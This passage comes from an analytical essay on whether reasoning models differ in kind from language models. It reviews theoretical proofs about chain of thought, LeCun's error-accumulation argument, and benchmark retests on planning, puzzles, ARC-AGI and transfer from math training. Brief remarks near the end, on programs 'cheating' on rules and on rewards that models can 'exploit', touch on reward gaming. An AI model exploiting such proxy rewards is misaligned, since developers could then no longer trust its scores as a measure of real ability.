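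However, the base model sometimes makes suitable choices by chance, and it solved as many AIME problems as the trained model when each had 256 attempts. This pair of models therefore provides no good evidence that training made it possible to solve problems that were previously out of reach. Training did nearly double the model's success rate on a single attempt, which counts as a new ability if the term includes solving problems more dependably.

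Sanfilippo can support his view that reasoning models grow out of language models by pointing out that the base model wrote nearly all of the successful text, using habits it had learned by predicting words. The evidence is mixed on the stronger claim that reinforcement learning merely activates reasoning ability the base model already has. With a fixed opening, Qwen3-14B matched its trained version on AIME 2024, but for Qwen3-4B-Base neither an opening word nor power sampling came close to the full gain on the AIME. Those who consider reasoning models a new stage can reply that, at least in the smaller model, reinforcement learning corrected decisions that the base model usually got wrong.

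## Whether written reasoning removes the theoretical limits of language models

Some critics argue that the way language models produce text prevents them from reasoning reliably, however they are trained. Two of their arguments are precise enough to check mathematically. One is that a transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, no matter how hard the question is. The other, which LeCun popularized, is that small errors accumulate until a long answer is almost certainly wrong.

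### A thousand swaps and a fixed number of layers

Suppose five people occupy five rooms, and a document lists 1,000 occasions on which two of them swapped rooms. The order of the swaps matters, so the obvious way to find where everyone ends up is to follow the swaps one at a time, which takes 1,000 steps. A transformer that has to answer at once doesn't have 1,000 steps available, because it processes all the words in parallel and has the same number of layers however many swaps there are.

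Computer scientists describe this kind of shallow parallel computation with circuits. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length, such as $n^2$. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier proof that a transformer answering without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. Tracking five items through any number of swaps is among the hardest problems in a larger class, NC1, whose circuits get slowly deeper as the input grows. If the two classes differ, as most experts believe, no single transformer can track the items correctly for every number of swaps without intermediate steps.

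Writing intermediate tokens removes this obstacle. The model writes the arrangement after the first swap, reads it back together with the second swap, writes the next arrangement, and so on. Each step is easy, and the network runs again for every token, so the number of consecutive steps grows with the text. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds for an input of length $n$:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
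|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About $\log n$ | Little more, if anything |
| About $n$ | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of states, including the swaps |
| A polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ | Exactly the problems in P, which a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved similar results for school mathematics. A transformer with five layers and a fixed width can evaluate long arithmetic expressions if it writes out the working. To give the answer at once, a network with a fixed number of layers would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the expression.

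Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, showed that a chain of thought can imitate any circuit, using one token per gate. For each gate, the network looks up the input values in the earlier text, computes the output and writes it down. They also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. Without a chain of thought, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. The transformers still could not solve the task when they were given the intermediate results as extra training targets but could not write them down before answering. The written steps therefore helped by allowing more computation, not just by providing more information during training.

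However long a chain of thought is, a transformer with a longer one can also solve more problems. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that transformers can solve some problems in about $n^{1.01}$ steps that they cannot solve in about $n$ steps.

### What the proofs assume

The claimed limits on models that answer without written reasoning depend on an unproven conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that nobody has even shown TC0 to be smaller than P. The proofs also describe idealized networks. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. In their proofs of what transformers can compute, they also simplify attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a newer proof that transformers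 with the usual form of attention can carry out any computation if the chain of thought has no length limit.

In practice, the length of a reasoning chain is limited. With an input of $n = 1{,}000$ items, a chain of $n^2$ steps requires a million tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal concede that polynomially long chains are probably impractical for large models.

The impossibility result also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it can't explain why a real model fails on a short one. A network could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and continue until one rearrangement remained. Large models have dozens of layers, and ten rounds would be enough for 1,000 swaps, because $2^{10}=1{,}024$.

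### What training finds

Even if a proof shows that some setting of the weights solves a problem, training may not find that setting. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested 25 open models on swaps among four boxes. When the models had to answer immediately, even the capable ones fell to chance, about 4%, once a problem had four swaps.

The conjecture about TC0 does not explain this failure. Combining four swaps in pairs takes only two rounds. The rearrangements of four boxes also have a mathematical property called solubility, which those of five boxes lack. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that one idealized kind of transformer can track any soluble system without writing anything down. So a shallow method exists for four boxes, at least for idealized transformers, but training had not produced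 it.

The same models did much better when they wrote the arrangement after each swap, following three worked examples in the prompt. With 24 swaps, the base version of Qwen3-14B was right 97.7% of the time. The version with further training, which Xin ran with its long reasoning turned off, was right 99.7% of the time, so the base model already had almost all of this ability.

The extra power therefore comes from writing intermediate tokens, which any autoregressive model can do. This supports Sanfilippo's view that reasoning models are not a new kind of machine. Feng, Merrill, Li and their colleagues all published their proofs before OpenAI released o1, so they had answered the argument from fixed layers before reasoning models existed. It was a good argument only against models that answer at once.

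Reinforcement learning can still teach a model to use this power without a worked example in the prompt. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies a task where the model must determine whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. The training text contains many short answers and a few long solutions. To learn the task, a model that only imitates this text needs enormous amounts of data or computation. Reinforcement learning makes the long solutions more common because they are right more often. This is a form of sharpening that gives the model access to computation it had rarely used. In a simplified setting, the paper proves that this works efficiently unless long solutions are exponentially rare in the data.

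A model that learns to write out steps on short problems may still fail on longer ones. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked which written procedures a transformer can learn from short examples and then continue correctly at any length. With a fixed vocabulary and an idealized learning process, these procedures solve only problems in TC0, so the theoretical benefit of the chain of thought disappears. One difficulty is finding the latest value of something that the text has updated many times. Giving each item a unique label and recording every change of value overcomes the limit, and a similar format improved the results of pretrained models. The theorem covers guaranteed success at every length, so it doesn't rule out a model that works at all the lengths its users need.

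### LeCun's formula

LeCun's argument starts from the chance $e$ that a given token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

He had been making this argument since at least 2023 and was still making it a year after o1's release. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in slides for a September 2025 seminar at New York University.

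The table shows the formula's predictions when one token in 1,000 contains an error, both without correction and when the model corrects 99% of its errors.

| Length in tokens | No repairs | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 100,000 | Practically 0% | 37% |

With repairs, the decline here is still exponential, but answers can be 100 times longer before the same decline occurs. We can therefore learn little about reasoning models from the formula alone, because the decline depends on how often they make errors that they never repair.

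### Are errors independent?

LeCun states on his slide that he assumes errors are independent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors are concentrated in a small share of "key tokens", and cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend meaningfully on distant context. If only 900 of 10,000 tokens carried a 0.1% risk of error, the chance of success would be 41%. However, if 0.1% is the average over all 10,000 tokens, concentrating the same total risk in 900 of them still leaves the chance of success near zero. The objection therefore requires evidence that the average error rate is low, not just that errors are unevenly distributed.

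Success rates would be higher than LeCun's formula predicts if errors clustered in particular answers. For example, if all the errors were in half of the answers, the other half would be correct however long they were.

But dependence between errors can also lead to more errors. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models were better at predicting the last digit of a product when the digits before it were correct. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so mistakes in the earlier digits should not affect it. The paper suggests that after making a mistake, a model may continue with text that fits a wrong answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured a similar effect on long tasks, where models, including larger ones, made more errors at later steps if their history contained more errors.

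*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a rough formula for this effect. If $\bar q$ is the error rate with a clean history and $c$ measures the influence of earlier errors, the rate at step $t$ is about

$$q_t\approx\bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

With $c$ = 0.01, the error rate at step 200 is about seven times the rate at the start. The researchers did not fit this formula to data, but it shows that LeCun's assumption of a constant error rate can be too optimistic for conventional models. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, reasoning models did not show the effect.

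### Can the model recover?

LeCun's formula also assumes that errors are permanent. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still defends this assumption, stating that an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself". A model can't delete a token it has written, but it can correct an error in the text that follows. In a chain of thought, a corrected error does no harm as long as the final answer is right.

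Treating errors as permanent suits some other outputs better. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) judges a whole output by its distance from a correct one, because each error changes the text that later tokens depend on. This standard makes sense for a finished program or report, where an uncorrected mistake remains in the product.

If every error is repairable, the exponential decline disappears. Suppose a model that is on track goes wrong with probability $a$ at each token, and one that has gone wrong recovers with probability $r$. The chance $p_t$ of being on track then follows

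$$p_{t+1}=p_t(1-a)+(1-p_t)\,r$$

and settles at $r/(a+r)$. With $a$ = 0.1% and $r$ = 1%, it settles at 91% and stays there, whether the text runs to 10,000 tokens or a million.

Writing out steps does not by itself make a model correct its mistakes. In another part of the box experiment, Xin replaced one arrangement in a model's solution with a wrong one and let the model continue. No model returned to the right arrangement more than 6% of the time, and the 14-billion-parameter models almost always carried the error through to the answer. The worked examples in the prompt included no checking, and the models were not using long reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes checking much more common, as R1-Zero's training showed, so it can raise $r$ without changing the architecture. Models still sometimes write a correct check and then ignore it, so $r$ is well below 100%.

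### Measurements on long tasks

The best test is to measure how accuracy falls as the same task gets longer. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Lee (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B this way on rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, the model correctly answered only 3 of 100 problems with two rearrangements. The table shows how often it got every step right when it wrote out its reasoning.

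| Rearrangements | Problems with every step right |
|---|---|
| 8, 16 or 32 | 200 of 200 |
| 64 | 23 of 25 |
| 128 | 6 of 8 |
| 256 | 1 of 4 |

At 32 rearrangements, the model wrote more than 7,000 tokens. If it had made uncorrected errors at a rate of 0.1% per token, it would have succeeded less than once in 1,000 attempts, but it succeeded in all 50. On longer problems, accuracy seems to fall faster than a constant error rate would predict. Given the result at 64 rearrangements, a constant rate would lead to about 72% accuracy at 256. This resembles the pattern in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), whose formula implies that a model corrects its errors until a problem passes a certain complexity, after which accuracy drops quickly. However, the difference could be chance, because there were only four problems at the longest length.

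Lee also gave ten recent models documents describing 1,000 room swaps among five people. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five documents right, while four other models got none right. Sonnet typically wrote about 28 to 31 tokens of reasoning per swap at every length tested, which is close to the linear growth the theory requires. It wrote about 27,700 tokens for each 1,000-swap document. If LeCun's constant error rate per token were $e$ = 0.1%, the chance of even one such success would be about one in a trillion.

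These results contradict LeCun's claim that only a major redesign could fix the problem, at least for tasks of this length. They do not show that reasoning models can handle tasks of any length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* includes sequences of up to about 64,000 changes, and leading models scored nearly zero on its hardest problems. Writing out 64,000 swaps at Sonnet's rate would take about 1.8 million tokens, so a model could reach its token limit even if it made no errors.

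A chain of thought is also a slow way to keep exact records. In another part of Lee's study, seven models only had to list the swaps, and a small conventional program applied them in order. All seven got every document right, including the four that had got no 1,000-swap document right by reasoning, and Sonnet's typical time for 1,000 swaps fell from 136 seconds to 10. Lee works for a company and was testing his own method, but the result fits a practical version of the critics' case, that conventional software should keep the records when a task allows it.

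## Whether the old failures persist in tests

Besides arguing from theoretical limits, critics of language models published tests on which the models did badly. Researchers have since repeated or extended several of these tests with reasoning models. The old failures should vanish or change form if reasoning models are a new kind of system, whereas if they are better systems of the same kind, the failures should keep their form but shrink, or appear only on harder problems.

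### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

A language model learns to predict text, so it may do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task doesn't depend on likelihood. For example, reversing a list of words takes the same steps whether the result is a sensible sentence or nonsense. But in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the linguist Tom McCoy and his colleagues found that language models did better when the result was a likely sequence.

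McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated part of that study with o1-preview. One task was to decode shift ciphers, which Chollet had used as an example. o1-preview decoded 92% of messages when the hidden text was most likely and 47% when it was least likely. It also did better with likely answers on the other three tasks, which were decoding Pig Latin, reversing lists, and swapping certain words with the words before them. On all four tasks, it tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

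The researchers also compared common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, forming an acronym from the first letter of each word is common in online text, while using the second letter is rare. The five older models were much less accurate on at least some of the rare versions, but o1-preview scored about the same on both. On acronyms, it scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one.

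These tests may have been too easy to reveal a gap, so McCoy and colleagues made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1-preview sorted better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded ciphers with the common shift of 13 and the rare shift of 12 equally well when the hidden message was very likely, but did worse on the rare shift when the message was less likely.

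The effect of rare tasks therefore shrank and moved to harder cases, while the effect of unlikely answers stayed large. McCoy and colleagues expect a model to show traces of everything its training rewarded, and o1 probably learned from both next-word prediction and reasoning problems. That suggests o1 is a better language model rather than a new kind of system. But o1-preview used far more tokens on the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy. It could apparently handle unfamiliar tasks by working longer, which a model that only looks up answers could not do.

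### Planning with disguised names

Kambhampati's group created PlanBench in 2022 to test whether language models can plan. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, where a solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, contains the same problems but disguises the names so that they no longer indicate what an action does. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions, but a system that relies on familiar text should do worse on the disguised one.

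*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared o1-preview with earlier models. The table shows how many of 600 problems each model solved without a worked example in the prompt.

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

The earlier models had solved almost none of the disguised problems. GPT-4 reached only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised words back. In case the published disguise had appeared in o1's training data, the researchers made a new one from random strings. o1-preview still solved 224 of the 600 problems, while the earlier models had solved none. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar loss on problems about delivering packages, where disguising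 the names lowered o1-preview's score from 94% to 52%.

o1-preview also had trouble with larger problems. It solved only 24% of 110 undisguised problems that needed at least 20 moves, and most of those needed fewer than 28. The researchers then added a contradictory goal to 100 small problems, which made them impossible. o1-preview recognized 27 of them as unsolvable and wrote a complete but wrong plan for 54.

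Later models have largely solved the original test. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, without outside help, averaged 97% on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. Its scores on the four sets were very close, so Mystery Blocksworld's disguise was no longer a special obstacle for that model. But the same paper found that GPT-5.4 did much worse alone than with a system of agents that used a formal planning language, so not every recent model had reached this level.

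PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, which is too few to test the newest models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 new problems of eight types, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. The researchers also replaced all the names with random strings.

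| System | Standard problems solved | Disguised problems solved | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek's R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Recognizing the disguised problems explains little of Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on them. Its chains of thought show that it often recognized four of the eight types, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. It never identified the other four, yet it lost seven problems in each group. It did write many more reasoning tokens when the names were disguised, much as o1-preview did on rare tasks.

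On planning, the failure shrank from nearly total to minor in about two years, but every language model that solved any standard problems still solved fewer disguised ones. Language models also remain weak on some types of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of 45 problems about exploring with rovers, while a conventional planner called LAMA solved 34. LAMA ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed far more computation.

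The largest jump in the table is from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, which was trained for problems that require reasoning. Corrêa and colleagues think this training probably explains the jump. The PlanBench results also suggest that this kind of training improves scores. If GPT-4o is o1's base model, as Kourabi and Patel assert, further training raised the Mystery Blocksworld score from 0 to 317 without a new base model.

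### Apple's growing puzzles

The most widely discussed evidence that reasoning models still break down comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. It used four puzzles that can be enlarged without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the researchers could add disks, but a larger disk still could not go on a smaller one. The formulas in the table give the fewest moves needed to solve a puzzle of size $n$.

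| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where models began to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to another peg | $2^n-1$ | 7 or 8 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers on a line | $(n+1)^2-1$ | 4 of each color |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their agents, keeping each actor away from rival agents unless the actor's own agent is present | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
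| Blocks World | Rearrange $n$ blocks | Depends on the layout | 30 blocks, for R1 |

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They gave the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The conventional models did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both kinds scored close to zero on the largest, so reasoning training had only raised the puzzle size at which the models failed.

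Two further results seemed harder to excuse. As puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model began to write less, although it had plenty of tokens left. When the researchers put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping in the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus took the study as support for his own critique and said Kambhampati was perhaps the first to show this kind of problem, in o1.

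### The rebuttals and their defects

The best-known reply came within days. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the experiments confused reasoning failures with practical limits. He made three main points:

- A full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi would exceed the models' output limits, and some models explicitly stopped to avoid writing too much.
- River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet the researchers had counted these cases as failures.
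- Several models could write a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, so they understood the method.

Lawsen is right about the unsolvable puzzles, but his point about output limits is weak by his own figures. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution for 8 disks takes roughly 2,600 tokens, and 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks. An earlier version of his paper gave much lower limits because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. Commenters pointed out that they do not. Lawsen also acknowledged that he had made an error in his token count and run too few trials of the program test. In that test, a model may also have simply memorized the program, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise.

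Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing and said he had intended the paper as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). The Decoder reports that the paper contains many mistakes, and Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as an "error-ridden joke". These faults do not make the impossible River Crossing puzzles a valid test.

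In response, Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, dropping Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with 6 or more pairs. They described the River Crossing cut as a change in the puzzle's structure and did not plainly admit that the dropped puzzles had been impossible. They also pointed out that models usually made their first illegal move long before reaching any output limit, at around move 40 of the 255 needed for 8 disks. R1 still collapsed when the randomness was removed from its choice of tokens.

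### Follow-up experiments

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. This kept every answer short, but success still fell sharply at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

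River Crossing gave a different result once the researchers used only solvable cases. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which took up to 200 crossings, yet it had the most trouble with 4 or 5 pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easier because two pairs can cross and one pair can return with the boat, and repeating this never separates an actor from their agent. No such simple routine works with the smaller boat, so the solver has to search for a safe order. Gemini also found 3 pairs with a boat for two easy, although most of the models Apple tested had collapsed there.

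Newer models still failed on large puzzles in 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5 logic puzzles at four levels of difficulty. For ten kinds of puzzle, GPT-5 solved all five trivial versions of each, but for nine of those kinds it solved none of the hard versions.

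The second study also provides mixed evidence on whether models still give up early. On five of the nine kinds of puzzle that GPT-5 failed, it wrote much less at the hard level than at the normal level. On Galaxies, for example, it averaged 5,402 tokens at the hard level and 17,833 at the normal level. But it wrote considerably more at the hard level on three other kinds, and about the same on the last.

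Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that he considers newer models, starting with GPT-5.5, free of this problem, but he gave no test results there. None of these follow-up studies tested GPT-5.5 on Apple's puzzles, so his claim still needs an independent check. Lee's experiment indirectly supports it, because GPT-6.1 Sol followed 1,000 room swaps, about as many steps as the 1,023 moves of a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi. However, the documents listed the swaps, while a Hanoi solver also has to work out each move.

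### What a sudden collapse can show

Utsho and colleagues hypothesize that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, while one that relies on shortcuts should collapse suddenly. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this test. It is LeCun's formula with moves in place of tokens, so if each move is right with probability $p$, the chance of solving a puzzle with $n$ disks is about

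$$P(\text{solved})=p^{\,2^n-1}$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate produces a sudden collapse.

| Disks | Moves | Solved if 99% of moves are right | Solved if 99.9% of moves are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0% | 2% |

A careful person who made occasional mistakes would show the same pattern. The formula also means that a model with a tenth as many errors would manage only about three more disks, so the number of disks understates progress.

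A constant error rate would explain why mistakes come long before the end of the solution, why asking for a few moves at a time did not help, and why supplying the method made no difference. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate seems to have risen with the size of the puzzle, since it completed more than 100 moves of the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks and fewer than 50 with 12. A constant rate also does not explain why it solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed at an 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer online. If so, the failure would reflect the same sensitivity to familiar material that McCoy and colleagues measured.

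As puzzles grow, reasoning models still fail, but on harder cases than earlier models did, though how much harder is unclear for the newest models. This is consistent with a more reliable system of the same kind. A breaking point alone is weak evidence, because researchers can enlarge a puzzle until any fallible solver fails. The error rate per move is more informative. If it stays the same as puzzles grow and when the names or rules are unfamiliar, the model is probably carrying out a general procedure, whereas if it rises, the model probably depends more on what it has seen before.

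### Puzzles and games with unknown rules

Unlike Apple's puzzles, which state the rules in the prompt, the ARC-AGI tests require the solver to work out the rules. After o3 did well on the original set, ARC Prize introduced a harder one, ARC-AGI-2. o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026. Scores rose faster on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, from a best of 0.50% at the launch in March 2026 to Astra's 62.7% under standard conditions six months later.

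The failure on ARC-AGI-2 has almost disappeared, and the one on ARC-AGI-3 has shrunk greatly. Scores on each new set started near zero, though, so success on one set did not fully carry over to the next. ARC Prize designs its tests to be hard for current AI, so the low first scores partly reflect its choice of tasks. The quick improvement afterward could come from more general ability, training on similar tasks, or both, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

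A low score on ARC-AGI-3 also does not always mean that the agent failed to understand the game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 as a coding agent. In one game, the agent completed every level but scored only 27%, presumably because the score also depends on efficiency.

Results in the same experiments were uneven. At its highest reasoning setting, an agent that described each game in text scored 100% on three of ten games but less than 3% on two others. On another game, the text agent scored 78%, while an agent that built a program to model the game scored 0%. A version that also tried to simplify its program scored 81%, and one that added checks scored 10%. The software around a language model, and perhaps luck, can therefore change a result as much as a new generation of models does.

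Mitchell's finding about shortcuts on visual analogy puzzles shows that a high score can mislead too. The intended rule might be to keep the largest shape, but the largest shape in every puzzle might also be red. A model that keeps the red shape will then get full marks without having found the rule, and will fail when the largest shape is blue.

This finding is a reason for caution about ARC-AGI-2, where a right answer doesn't show which rule the model used. It applies less to ARC-AGI-3, where a player acts on its idea of the rules over several levels, so a wrong idea is more likely to fail. Researchers can check whether a model has learned the intended rule by asking it to state the rule, or by changing the irrelevant features and testing it again.

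### Whether scores can reveal a new kind of system

Kambhampati's own group has interpreted similar results differently over time. In 2024, he and his colleagues wrote that o1 was "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier language models and appeared to be an approximate reasoner. They based this partly on its jump in PlanBench scores and partly on a guess that it tried out and evaluated chains of thought somewhat as AlphaGo evaluates moves. By 2026, he was applying his retrieval hypothesis to reasoning models too. In the meantime, R1 had produced results like o1's without such a search, though the PlanBench scores had not fallen.

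The scores fit gradual improvement better than a break. The penalty for disguised names fell from 100% to 41%, 26% and 6% across successive models, and o1-preview's accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was. But the best planner's penalty is now too small to support the old claim that language models cannot plan without familiar words.

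## Whether the gains reach beyond checkable tasks and keep growing with compute

In January 2025, the independent writer Gwern Branwen doubted that o1's gains would spread far beyond tasks whose answers a program can check, such as planning puzzles and competition problems. He thought that brilliance at coding would not make a model brilliant at booking plane tickets, and he noted that o1 had done worse than its predecessor on some benchmarks. He also expected progress to level off, because most fields have nothing like the rules of Go, which determine the winner and leave a program no way to cheat. Even in mathematics, software can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it was worth proving. He allowed that training on varied enough tasks might suddenly start to generalize.

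Epoch AI's 2025 essay similarly predicted that reasoning models would become superhuman mainly at "pure reasoning tasks", where pretraining text already covers the relevant knowledge and solutions are easy to check. It gave a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI would beat every individual mathematician at proving or disproving arbitrary statements within 30 days. It predicted that most economically valuable work would lag behind, and gave video editing as an example. The web explains how to operate the software but not how an expert judges a cut, and feedback on each decision is slow and expensive. It described legal writing and financial modeling as more promising, because good work in those fields is often easy to recognize.

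### What mathematical training carries over

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two versions of the base model Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems alone. One was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and the other was trained to imitate a larger reasoning model's correct solutions. The table gives average percentage scores on four tests of each kind.

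| Kind of test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning needed, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the reinforcement learning average for other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

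Practicing math therefore helped the model on other tasks when it learned from its own attempts, while imitating solutions damaged skills that those solutions did not use. Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 20 models from other teams. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the network's internal values and token probabilities much less than imitation did, which may be why it did less damage.

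The averages overstate the transfer. About two thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7% and every trained version scored at least 65%. A jump that large after any kind of training suggests that the base model had mostly failed to give usable answers. Reinforcement learning raised scores by 15 points on graduate-level science questions and 11 on code, but by less than 3 on healthcare exam questions and less than 1 on following instructions. Gwern was too pessimistic about neighboring subjects, but none of these tests closely resembles a task like booking a plane ticket.

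Transfer can also fail within a single kind of task. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model an output and the code of a function that alters strings of digits, then asked for several inputs that would produce that output. If the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, for example, the inputs 14, 19, 64 and 69 all produce 14. A solver can derive such inputs digit by digit or guess whole strings and test them.

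After reinforcement learning, the model usually derived its answers, even for functions it had never seen, and got about 90% right. On three harder variants, which asked for more answers, used longer strings, or used functions that change a string's length, it went back to guessing more often. The share of solutions that used derivation fell from 85% to below 50%, and accuracy on the hardest variant fell to 6%. In most failures, the model listed possible strings until it ran out of tokens.

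Adding an equal number of problems with exactly one answer to the training nearly doubled the use of derivation on the harder variants and greatly improved accuracy. The added problems resembled the test less than the original ones did, so the improvement came from the strategy that training rewarded. The mixture also helped slightly in ordinary mathematics, averaging 39.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 35.9% without it and 35.1% before any training. A model can learn a sound method and still stop using it when a problem looks different, and a developer who tests only on familiar problems would not notice.

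### Rewards for open-ended work

A developer who cannot rely on gains transferring from checkable tasks has to reward the target skill directly. This is hard for medical explanations and essays, because they have no single right answer and people cannot read millions of attempts. Developers can use learned reward models or language-model judges instead, but Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that these remain proxies for what the developer wants.

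A common substitute is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one question. Another language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last criteria, it earns 0.7. Because its criteria are explicit, a rubric should be harder to exploit than the learned rewards DeepSeek used for R1.

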